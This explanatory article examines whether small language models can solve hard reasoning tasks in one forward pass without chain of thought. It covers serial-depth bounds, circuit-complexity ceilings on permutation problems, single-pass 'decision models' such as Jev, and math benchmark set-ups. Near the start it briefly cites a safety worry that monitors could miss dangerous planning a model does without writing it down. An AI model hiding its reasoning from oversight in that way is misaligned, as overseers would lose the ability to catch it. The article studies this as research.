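# Can small language models solve hard reasoning tasks in a single pass, without chain of thought?

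## What it means to answer in a single pass

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. The model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer first updates the list at each position with information from the positions before it, a step called attention, and then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers.

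Training sets the parameters, the numbers that fix what each layer computes. A model with up to about 10 billion parameters counts as small; the largest commercial models probably have trillions. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes a stack built like Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's small open models, with 34 layers, 2,560 numbers per token, a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, and 3.2 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary table.

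To write a sentence, the model runs a forward pass, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again. Most of what people know as AI reasoning uses this loop to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which the model reads back as input before it answers. A single-pass answer comes straight from the probabilities at the end of one forward pass, with no intermediate steps written first.

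Single-pass answers are useful because they are fast. A program that needs thousands of small judgments a minute can't wait for a model to write out its reasoning each time. Measuring how much a model can do this way also matters for safety. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is motivated by the concern that developers and automatic monitors could not easily catch dangerous planning in a model that reasons at length without writing any of it down.

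### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A model processes all the tokens in its prompt at the same time, first through layer 1, then through layer 2, and so on. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes far more arithmetic than a prompt of 100, but most of the extra arithmetic happens in parallel. But the model writes its reply one token at a time, because it can't start on the tenth token until it has the ninth.

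Serial depth is the number of computing steps that have to happen one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat each Gemma 3 model as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and find the longest chain in which each operation waits for the one before it. For one pass of Gemma 3 4B, they get an upper bound of 6,036 + 10·log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the input. Doubling the length of the input adds ten steps to the bound, which reaches 6,206 at the maximum length. The bound for Gemma 3 27B is 11,662, less than twice that of the 4B model, although it has nearly seven times as many parameters.

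A chain of six thousand steps does not amount to a lot of thinking, because a good part of it is routine arithmetic, such as summing thousands of products to get a single number. The layer count is probably a better guide to how many dependent steps of reasoning could fit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) likewise describes the depth of a standard model between written tokens as proportional to its number of layers.

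Within a single pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. If Gemma 3 4B computes a result in layer 30, only the four remaining layers can use it. When the model writes a token, that token is fed into the first layer of the next pass, so every layer can use it. Twenty chained passes allow up to about 124,000 serial steps, compared with 6,206 for one pass, but the user has to wait for all twenty to run.

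*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum 42 + 79 as an example. To answer in one pass, the model receives "42 + 79 =" and must put most of its probability on 121 as the next token. (This assumes a vocabulary with a token for 121. A model that splits numbers into digits needs three passes just to write the answer.) Within that pass, its layers have to handle the units, the carry and the tens, or else recall the answer from training. With a chain of thought, the model can first write "2 + 9 = 11, 40 + 70 = 110". Both partial results are then in the input as text, and the pass that produces the answer only has to add 110 and 11.

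A sum this small doesn't require a chain of thought. If a problem has forty operations, each using the result of the one before, a model that writes out its reasoning can write more lines. A single-pass model still has only 34 layers, and it runs out of them unless it finds a shortcut. Complexity theorists have made this limit precise for some tasks, such as multiplying long lists of permutations.

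### Three conditions that share one name

Researchers and vendors use "no chain of thought" to describe at least three set-ups, and what a score shows depends heavily on which one produced it.

Under the strictest definition, the model runs only once. The evaluator takes the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to the token right after the prompt, so the model generates no text in which it could work through intermediate steps.

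A looser set-up caps the output at a small number of tokens, such as ten. The model runs one pass per token, so ten tokens allow ten passes, and "110 + 11 = 121" fits within them. Lei and colleagues point out that a short reply can contain the step that solves the problem in one compact equation. A tight cap still leaves little room for long derivations, so scores under it are usually closer to single-pass scores than to scores with full written reasoning. How close they are depends on the cap and on what the model wrote.

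Many current models are hybrids that can either write a long chain of thought in a separate block or skip the block in a "non-thinking" mode. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes the usual ways of making a model skip it, in which the software inserts before the reply either an empty thinking block or one that contains only a sentence indicating that the thinking is over. The model can still work the problem out in the reply itself.

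Models can still reason in their visible replies when their thinking mode is off. Lei and colleagues tested six widely used models, splitting each reply into the final answer and the text before it. They had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether the earlier text contained a step of inference, and five human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average. With thinking switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model of 284 billion parameters, still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across the five models whose thinking mode switches off fully, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Most replies still contained other text, so accuracy would probably fall further if every reply were a bare answer.

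The most useful evidence for small models comes from *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026). Developers sometimes train a hybrid model further in its non-thinking mode and report large gains on mathematics. To find out where such gains come from, Liu and Honavar trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and MiniCPM4.1-8B this way and tested them on 120 competition problems. They also measured each original model's average internal state at layer 20 in both modes, and took the difference as the direction from non-thinking to thinking.

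Adding that direction to the original model in non-thinking mode, without any training, reproduced 92 to 110% of the best trained version's gain in accuracy. In nine trained versions that had improved, removing the shift that training had caused along this direction eliminated 42 to 79% of the gain. So a large part of the apparent improvement in quick answering was the old thinking behaviour occurring in non-thinking mode.

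The best trained version of Qwen3-8B solved 47.2% of the competition mathematics problems in non-thinking mode, but this isn't a single-pass result, because the model wrote out solutions containing typical phrases of deliberation. A single-pass score that high would be remarkable for an 8-billion-parameter model. The part of the gain that survived the intervention also came from a model that was writing throughout. A score from a non-thinking mode shows what a model does in one pass only if the evaluator also checked that the reply contained nothing but the answer.

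### Supplied options and the guessing baseline

A single pass produces probabilities for only one token, so single-pass tests tend to list the possible answers and have the model choose one. This format changes what a score means.

The simpler one is luck. With four options, blind guessing gets 25% right; with yes or no, 50%; on an open-ended question, next to nothing. This is the guessing baseline, and a score means little without it. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *K* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

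$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{K}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

If a model either solves a question or guesses at random, 60% accuracy means it solved about 47% of four-option questions, but only 20% of yes/no questions. This assumption is crude, since a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time on the remaining pair. Uneven data can also raise the baseline. If 80% of support tickets aren't urgent, a program that always answers "not urgent" scores 80% without using the tickets' content.

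Answer options can also make the problem itself easier. If the options for 42 + 79 are 118, 121, 124 and 127, a model can find the answer without carrying, because 2 + 9 ends in 1 and only 121 does too. If the options are 111, 121, 131 and 141, the last digit doesn't help, because all four end in 1. Two multiple-choice tests with the same questions and the same guessing baseline can therefore require quite different amounts of computation. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions in several formats, showing candidate answers made it much easier for models to reply with the answer alone. When models were told not to think, their accuracy also held up fairly well on yes/no and multiple-choice questions but fell more on open-ended ones.

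### Decision models

A commercial product built around the single pass with supplied options has existed since September 2026. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that takes a state (the text or data to judge), a question and a set of options from the caller, and returns a probability for each option from one forward pass, without generating text. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for such models, denotes the state by *s*, the question by *q* and the options, which it calls outcomes, by $c_1, \dots, c_K$, with probabilities $p(c_k)$ that sum to 1.

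The first was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, worked at OpenAI on the methods behind ChatGPT. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) markets Jev as a "System One model", after the fast, intuitive half of the mind in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Jev takes three types of question. For a *choice*, it picks from a list of up to 255 options. For a *score*, it places the input on a scale with 2 to 10 levels, each with a description, and also gives an expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. For a *noul* (short for Bernoulli), it gives the probability that a statement is true.

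*What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from Jevals, a site that benchmarks these models, records an example. A customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced, that two contractors need paying by Friday, and that the status page shows no problem. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the ticket, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply today, and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-step scale of frustration, it gave "Frustrated" a probability of 0.66. Jev returned all four answers together in 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a conventional language model from Google, took 1.38 seconds to answer the same questions in text, and its answers all matched Jev's.

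Almeida claims that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, 40 to 200 times faster than language models of similar ability on suitable questions, and costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output. The large multiples depend on comparing Jev with frontier models that take 3 to 329 seconds to respond. Ibryam (2026), in *Jev and LLMs*, notes that TypeSafe itself places its headline figures at the high end of what it expects in practice. In Jevals' own tests, Jev had a median response time of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models, so it was at most about five times faster. A thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the other models, the cheapest of which cost slightly less than Jev.

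Almeida also writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". Rašić (2026) explains in *Analyzing Jev, a new AI model* that this means Jev can't return anything outside the options the caller defined. It can still pick the wrong option.

Nobody outside TypeSafe knows how big Jev is. Rašić guesses that it could be a hundred times the size of ModernBERT, a modern text classifier, which would give it 40 billion parameters and put it well outside the small range. The company hasn't published the architecture either. Rastogi (2026) points out in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* that TypeSafe's documentation describes Jev as evaluating questions "in parallel and in isolation", which leaves open whether they share a forward pass. A good score from Jev is therefore weak evidence about small models. The open copies are better evidence because their sizes and workings are public.

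These copies differ mainly in the readout, the way they take an answer from the model's internal state. The simplest method is to label the options A, B, C and so on, run the prompt through an ordinary language model, and take the probabilities of those letters as the next token, rescaled to sum to 1. This needs no new parameters. Nimble, an open model with 9 billion parameters, uses this method after some extra training. But according to Ding and colleagues, letter probabilities also reflect things unrelated to the question, such as an option's position in the list.

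The alternative is a trained scoring head, a small extra component that reads the model's internal state directly. *SecJev* (2026) gives the formula for Kev, an open copy built on Qwen models. Let $h_d$ be the internal state at the marker that ends the prompt, and $h_k$ the state at the end of option *k*. The head shrinks each to 256 numbers with learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and offsets $b_Q$ and $b_K$, and measures how well they match:

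$$z_k = \frac{(W_Q h_d + b_Q)^\top (W_K h_k + b_K)}{\sqrt{256}}.$$

The head scores each option together with its description, and the softmax function then turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities. The caller can change the options on every request.

The choice of readout matters very little. Rastogi trained five readouts on the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same data, and all five reached between 81.3 and 82.0% accuracy, although the largest had about fifty times the parameters of the smallest newly designed one. Moving to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 added 4 percentage points on questions from familiar sources and 11 on questions from unfamiliar ones. This is what we would expect if the layers below the readout determine whether the model finds the answer, and the readout only extracts it. Rastogi also compared versions of the same model with and without training in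 written reasoning, and they tied. That training apparently gave no advantage when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, but the tasks were everyday judgments about English text, and harder problems might separate the versions.

Critics reply that none of this is new. Sorting text into categories the caller describes in words, without training examples, is zero-shot classification, and people did it long before September 2026. Rašić likens Jev to the older BERT family of classifiers and reads "System One" as marketing for "it's not a reasoning model". Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, first thought Jev would be easy to build and later concluded that it is essentially a text classifier, but far more general than usual and better than expected.

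In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) criticizes Jev's probabilities. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.7. Two companies may define spam identically but receive very different mail, yet Jev returns the same number to both for the same message and prompt, so it can't be calibrated for both. This argument seems right, though limited in scope. Molas proposes recalibrating the outputs on one's own labelled examples.

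TypeSafe largely accepts that Jev is for quick judgments. Its *Introduction* to the product compares a good question to one that a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and advises users to break up anything that needs extended reasoning and combine the answers in code. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that the company's documentation also rules out counting, comparing dates and arithmetic, which would leave even 42 + 79 to the surrounding code.

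## Multiplying long lists of permutations, and what theory says about one pass

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. For example, if five cups, A to E, sit in five slots, one permutation moves the cup in slot 1 to slot 2, the cup in slot 2 to slot 3 and the cup in slot 3 to slot 1, which turns ABCDE into CABDE. Doing several permutations in a row has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. A group of permutations is a collection that contains every product of its members and, for each member, the permutation that undoes it. The word problem of a group is to name the product of a given list of its members.

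Multiplying permutations is a simplified version of keeping track of a changing situation. It's also one of the few tasks where theorists can give a figure for the best accuracy a single pass could reach.

Take a list of four moves, where an arrow takes the cup in one slot to the next slot named:

1. 1→2→3→1
2. 3→4→5→3
3. 2→3→4→2
4. 1→4→5→1

Step by step, the cups go from ABCDE to CABDE, CAEBD, CBAED and finally DBACE. Each step depends on the arrangement from the previous step.

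The other method combines moves in pairs. A cup that starts in slot 2 goes to slot 3 under move 1, then to slot 4 under move 2, so the first pair takes slot 2 to slot 4. Doing this for every slot gives 1→2, 2→4, 3→1, 4→5, 5→3 for the first pair. A second person could work out the second pair at the same time, without knowing anything about the first, and would get 1→4, 2→3, 3→5, 4→2, 5→1. Combining the two results gives 1→3, 3→4, 4→1, with slots 2 and 5 unchanged, so ABCDE again becomes DBACE.

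A list of *n* moves takes about log₂ *n* rounds this way, so eight moves take three rounds, 128 take seven and a thousand take ten. A model that writes a chain of thought can use the first method and write down the arrangement after every move. In a single pass, a long enough list will need more layers than the model has, unless there is a shortcut.

Some groups have a shortcut. Adding up minutes on a clock face is also a word problem, for a group of 60 members that mathematicians write as ℤ₆₀. Because order doesn't matter there, a machine that can add many numbers at once can sum all the minutes in one step and take the remainder after dividing by 60. Order does matter when swapping cups, and the standard hard case is A₅, the group of 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of two-cup swaps can produce. Random guessing would be right 1/60 of the time, or 1.7%.

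### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets circuits count. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. A gate may read any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length.

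William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, lies inside TC⁰. Attention and the other operations in a layer consist of sums, products and comparisons, each of which majority circuits can do in a fixed number of steps. A fixed number of layers therefore makes a circuit of fixed depth, and a longer input makes it wider but not deeper. The step count that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for Gemma 3 4B does increase slowly with input length, probably because they add numbers two at a time, whereas a TC⁰ gate can read all of them together. The proof assumes that the model stores each number with enough bits to count the positions in its input.

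TC⁰ is a large class that includes sorting, and multiplying and dividing numbers of any length, so whether a task belongs to it has little to do with how hard people find the task. Merrill and Sabharwal connect the limit to how well transformers parallelize in training, which is why they became dominant. They expect any architecture that people can train at the same scale to have similar limits.

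### The ceiling of a task

TC⁰ is defined by getting every input right. People who use a model mostly want to know how often it is right. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it, where shallow means within TC⁰. If *x* is a random input of length *n* and *y(x)* its correct answer, the ceiling is

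$$\text{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\left[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\right],$$

where *C* ranges over all randomized circuits with depth at most *d* and at most $n^s$ gates. Both *d* and *s* have to stay fixed as *n* grows, because at any single length a large enough circuit could hold every answer in a table.

He and colleagues then sort tasks by how badly shallow circuits fail on them. A task is *inherently serial* if no shallow circuit gets every input right. The term comes from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A task is *average-case serial* if every shallow circuit fails on at least a fixed share of long inputs, and *maximally serial* if shallow circuits can do no better than guessing.

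| Group | Guessing baseline | Ceiling on long random lists | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℤ₆₀ (clock minutes) | 1/60 | 1 | order doesn't matter |
| A₄ × ℤ₅ (60 members) | 1/60 | 1 | commutative groups stacked in a few levels |
| S₅ (all 120 permutations of five objects) | 1/120 | 1/60 | counting the odd permutations rules out half the answers |
| A₅ | 1/60 | 1/60 | none |

The mix of inputs matters as much as the task. Suppose that nearly all the lists someone needs to multiply contain at most three moves that change anything, and every other move is "leave the cups alone". A shallow circuit can find those three moves by counting and then multiply them, so it will be right nearly every time, even though multiplying arbitrary lists in A₅ remains inherently serial. Many business workloads may also have a hard worst case that rarely occurs.

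A shallow circuit can't do even slightly better than guessing on random lists from A₅, because one that did could be turned into a shallow circuit that solves every list. The result goes back to Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola in 2013, and He and colleagues give their own proof. Any list $g_1, \dots, g_n$ can be disguised by drawing random permutations $h_0, \dots, h_n$ and replacing each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$, where $h^{-1}$ undoes $h$. Neighbouring disguises cancel, so the product of the new list is $h_0^{-1}(g_1 \cdots g_n)h_n$, and anyone who knows $h_0$ and $h_n$ can recover the original product. The disguised list is random whatever the original was, so the circuit's edge applies to it. The new circuit runs the old one on many disguised copies in parallel, undoes the disguises and tallies the answers. Given how often the old circuit makes each kind of error, the structure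 of A₅ guarantees that only the true product fits the tally. All this takes a fixed number of steps, so the new circuit is still shallow.

### Three theorems about the chain

The three main theorems of He and colleagues all rest on the lemma that running a transformer a fixed number of times, with each output fed into the next run, still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. Ten passes make the circuit ten times as deep as one pass does, but the depth still doesn't grow with the input. An output cap of ten tokens, which some researchers count as "no chain of thought", therefore leaves the model with the same theoretical limit as one pass, even though it helps on short problems.

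*Necessity* concerns a model that writes its chain as usual and then has it replaced with something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or the question repeated. The model's accuracy can't exceed the task's ceiling, because the answer now depends only on the question and the replacement, so the passes that wrote the original chain contribute nothing and the remaining procedure has two stages.

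*Depth* concerns imitations of the chain. Let *η* be the average distance between the chains a model writes and the chains some shallow process writes, where 0 means that the two produce identical distributions and 1 means that they never overlap. Then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta.$$

Replacing the model's chains with imitations changes its accuracy by at most *η*, and by Necessity, a model given imitations can't exceed the accuracy ceiling. So if a model gets 90% of long A₅ lists right, its chains are at least 0.88 away from anything a shallow process could produce. No training method could compress those chains into a small, fixed number of tokens and keep the same accuracy.

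*Locality* requires that a shallow circuit be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain, because the model gives its answer in one pass after the chain stops. A single-pass model can also check a calculation that it couldn't do itself, if the chain lists every running product. Each product follows from the previous one and the next move, so the model can check all of them in parallel. If the chain contains only a conclusion, checking it is as hard as solving the problem.

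He and colleagues apply the lemma to Jev, which they treat as a one-pass transformer with an empty chain. Jev's design is undisclosed, so this is a guess, but the lemma would cover any transformer that runs a fixed number of times. They also assume that the ceiling is 1 for Jev's intended tasks, such as classification and routing. This is plausible, but nobody has worked out the ceiling for a task like routing a support ticket.

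### What is proved and what is assumed

The placement of a single pass in TC⁰ and the three theorems need no unproved assumption. The ceilings of 1/60 for A₅ and S₅ do. They rest on the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth that grows with log *n*. The pairing method puts every finite group's word problem in NC¹. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the A₅ problem is also among the hardest in that class, so a TC⁰ circuit for it would pull all of NC¹ down into TC⁰. (He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger form, in which shallow circuits fail at every large length and not just at infinitely many.)

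One version of the theory doesn't need the assumption. If a model stores each number with a fixed number of bits, however long its input, a single pass can be computed by AC⁰ circuits, which have no majority gates. Parity, or whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is provably maximally serial for AC⁰. But small transformers that He and colleagues trained to answer without a chain solved parity at least 99.7% of the time in 15 of 18 runs, at lengths from 8 to 256. TC⁰ therefore looks like the better description at practical lengths, though the hard numbers for TC⁰ depend on the assumption.

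The separation between TC⁰ and NC¹ still seems to be open, although AI systems settled many old problems in theoretical computer science in 2026. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) listed the gap between constant and logarithmic depth as widely believed but unproven. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described super-polynomial lower bounds for general TC⁰ as "a central open problem". The October catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists forty families of results in theoretical computer science from an internal OpenAI model, and none of the titles concerns TC⁰ and NC¹. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional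 complexity classes.

A separation would have to rule out circuits of every polynomial size at every fixed depth, and the known results are far from that. For circuits with just two layers of threshold gates, which are majority gates with weighted votes, the best lower bound stayed below *n*² gates for a decade, until Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved a higher one in March, in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*.

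The widespread belief that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is also weaker evidence than it was a year ago. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent OpenAI algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logic puzzles are. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, the ceiling for A₅ would be 1, but single-pass models would still have to find the circuit in training, which may be the harder part.

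### Small transformers on lists of 8 to 128

To test the theory, He and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on lists of random group members, with one token per member. The models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and represented each token with 512 numbers. By the usual rule of thumb, they had 6 to 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 3 4B.

Four-layer models that learned to write the running product after each move got every A₅ list right, at every length from 8 to 128. Replacing this chain of products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template cut accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the level of guessing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not remove this dependence on the chain. At length 32, models trained this way scored 71 to 80% with their chains and 1.4 to 1.9% without them.

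This agrees with Necessity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because erasing the chain also reduced accuracy to the baseline on ℤ₆₀, where the ceiling is 1. A model that has only learned to read its answer off a chain will fail without one, whatever the ceiling is.

The models that never had a chain are a better test. During training, He and colleagues gave them the correct running product as a target at every position, so they had as much feedback as a chain would have provided. The table gives how far into an A₅ list each model's running products stayed at least 90% accurate.

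| Layers | Moves tracked in one pass | Accuracy on whole lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | collapses at length 16 |
| 4 | about 30 | collapses at length 64 |
| 8 | about 110 | still 88.6% at length 64 |

For a given number of layers, the stretch of moves a model tracked levelled off as the lists got longer. We would expect this if depth were the limit, and it's the best experimental support for the theory. Combining moves only in pairs would take three rounds for 8 moves and five for 30, so the two shallower models must have combined more than two moves at a time.

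Trained models also scored well below what theory allows on some groups. On A₄ × ℤ₅, which a shallow circuit can solve perfectly, models without chain of thought scored 25% at length 128. They almost perfectly computed the part of the product that depends only on how many times each element appears, then guessed among the four remaining answers. When the final answer was the only training target, models learned nothing on any of the groups, not even ℤ₆₀ at length 8.

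He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every second, fourth or eighth running product and so on, and every shortened chain left accuracy at the baseline. They conclude that a chain has to grow with the input. But a four-layer model can track about 30 moves in one pass, so it has more than enough depth for two moves per written step. The models with half-length chains must have failed because they never learned in training to combine two moves in one step.

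### The same lists in words

He and colleagues also gave the A₅ problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt names 60 orientations of an object, lists the rotations to apply, and states for each rotation where it leads from every orientation, so the models don't need to know any group theory. With up to 2,048 thinking tokens, accuracy on 200 lists per length was:

| Model | 4 rotations | 6 | 8 | 16 |
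|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 26% | 17% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 37% | 29% | 4% |

With no chain, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3% at any length.

The ceiling can't explain this. Four rotations take two rounds of pairing, and these models have dozens of layers. They did just as badly without a chain on ℤ₆₀ and A₄ × ℤ₅. He and colleagues had expected almost no drop on those two groups, and they report that the expectation failed. The models step through the list in writing and haven't learned any other way to do it. (Erasing the chain also costs open models much of their accuracy on competition mathematics, where nobody knows the ceiling.)

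A model with about 25 million parameters can track about 110 permutations in one pass after training on that specific task, while Qwen3, a general model with 32 billion parameters, can't track four. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small model had the multiplication table in its weights and Qwen3 had to look it up in the prompt. Still, models at this scale seem to be limited by what they have been trained to do long before they reach the theoretical limit.

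### Do limits on long inputs matter for short questions?

The ceilings hold only for sufficiently long inputs, and the length required can depend on the circuit's depth and size. Most questions people ask a fast model are short. A support ticket might require combining four facts, and no theorem about *n* going to infinity rules out doing that in one pass.

This objection is mostly right, and later theory supports it. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, can track any process with a fixed, finite set of states over *n* tokens. Multiplying in A₅ is one such process. Their proof uses the pairing method. They conclude that 32 layers, typical of a 7-billion-parameter model, are enough for 107 tokens, and 80 layers for 440,000. The figure of 107 leaves out the rounding in their formula.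 With rounding, the formula guarantees only 64 tokens for 32 layers, and Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers are just enough for 128.

They have a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, a task that resembles following a long chain of inferences. The transformer first records which points are directly linked, then which are within two links, then four, then eight. For each doubling, it checks whether every pair of points has a midpoint close enough to both. Each doubling takes two layers, and 32 layers cover 128 points. But for *n* points, the construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens to hold the midpoint checks, or about two million for 128 points, so it seems impractical.

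These are proofs that suitable weights exist. To see what training finds, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A₅ lists of up to 1,024 moves. They recorded the greatest length *n* at which the best model of each depth was still 95% accurate. The number of layers *d* followed

$$d = 4.8\,\log_2 n - 15.8,$$

so doubling the list costs about five layers, close to the four that the proof requires. The fit gives about 310 moves for 24 layers. It gives only 31 for 8 layers, where He and colleagues got about 110, so the constants clearly depend on the training set-up.

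The theory therefore doesn't rule out a small model answering a question with twenty dependent steps in one pass. But the steps have to combine in pairs, which requires a compact summary of what a sequence of steps does to every possible starting point. That summary is only five numbers for five cups, but it could be enormous for a page of contract conditions in which each condition changes how the next one applies.

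For other problems, nobody knows how to combine the steps in pairs. Two examples from Merrill and Sabharwal are working out the output of a logic circuit and deciding whether a set of if-then rules can all hold together. Logarithmic depth isn't enough for these unless NC = P, which would mean every problem with an efficient step-by-step algorithm also has an extremely fast parallel one. Most theorists doubt that NC = P, but this too is an open question. If the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each step takes three or four layers, a 34-layer model can do only about ten steps.

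A short chain of thought doesn't get around the limit either. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes only about log *n* tokens can still solve only problems in TC⁰, while one with about log *n* layers can probably solve some outside it. This is one reason researchers are interested in models that repeat their layers.

### What more parameters can change

A model gets more parameters from more layers or from greater width, meaning more numbers per token. For lists of permutations the two are worth very different amounts. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows as any polynomial in the input length. They also trained six-layer models with widths *w* from 128 to 1,024 and found

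$$n = 7.2\,\log_2 w - 41.7.$$

Doubling the width adds about seven moves to the list a model can handle, however long that list already is. A six-layer model of width 512 handles about 23 moves. By the paper's fits, reaching 46 would take five more layers, which nearly doubles the parameters. Without adding layers, it would take a width of about 4,600 and about 80 times the parameters, if the trend holds that far.

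Width probably helps here by adding memory. Memorizing the product of every pair of permutations in A₅ takes 3,600 entries. Memorizing every triple would let the model combine three permutations at a time, but the table grows 60-fold with each added permutation, to 216,000 entries for triples and about 13 million for sequences of four.

Larger models usually have more layers, but depth grows much more slowly than size, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds for Gemma 3 4B and 27B show. Most of the extra parameters go into storing more facts and recognizing more patterns. This can raise single-pass accuracy a lot on tasks where the ceiling is high, because a model that remembers an intermediate result doesn't have to compute it. On long random lists from A₅ there is nothing useful to remember, and if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, even a single-pass model with a trillion parameters would fall to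 chance accuracy, one in sixty, as the lists get longer.

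## Competition mathematics and science exams, with and without written reasoning

Unlike random lists of permutations, exam problems are short, and their writers chose them to have neat answers. Nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could reach on them. Researchers therefore can't predict from theory how much competition mathematics a model with 4 billion parameters should be able to solve without written reasoning, and have to test it.

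Most of the tests draw on the same few question sets. GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 high-school competition problems, rated by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a contest for some of the strongest high-school students in the United States, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The usual hard set for science is GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

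### Turning problems into options

A decision model needs options to choose from, and competition problems don't come with any. *SO-Arena* (November 2026) adds three wrong answers to each of 200 mathematics problems, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

Of the 600 wrong answers, 350 are mistakes that Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open model, made when the team gave it each problem 16 times without letting it reason. Another 228 are near misses generated by rules, and 22 are intermediate results from worked solutions, which someone might give after stopping a step early. The team listed the options in numerical order, spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions, and removed problems that could be answered from the options alone.

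That last precaution matters because other conversions have leaked hints. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, describe a ten-option version of GSM8K in which some of the wrong options pointed to the right one. It was part of the Decision Index, a public collection of tests for decision models. A later version of the index takes its wrong options from the answers to other problems, and their earlier models scored 0.7 to 1.8 points lower on it. The leak was small, and the replacement options can be implausible enough to rule out easily, such as 4,200 for the price of a sandwich.

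*SO-Arena*'s answer options probably bias scores in the opposite direction. The wrong options are numbers a small model gave when it had to answer immediately, and similar models will tend to pick them under the same constraint. Several of the benchmark's 4B models belong to the same Qwen3.5 family as that small model, so their single-pass scores may be a little low.

The team sorted the problems into tiers by the number of calculation steps for GSM8K and by the published level for MATH-500:

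- The easy tier has 30 GSM8K problems with at most three steps and 20 MATH-500 problems from level 1.
- The medium tier has 20 longer GSM8K problems and 30 from levels 2 and 3 of MATH-500.
- The hard tier has 70 problems from levels 4 and 5.
- The very hard tier has 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026.

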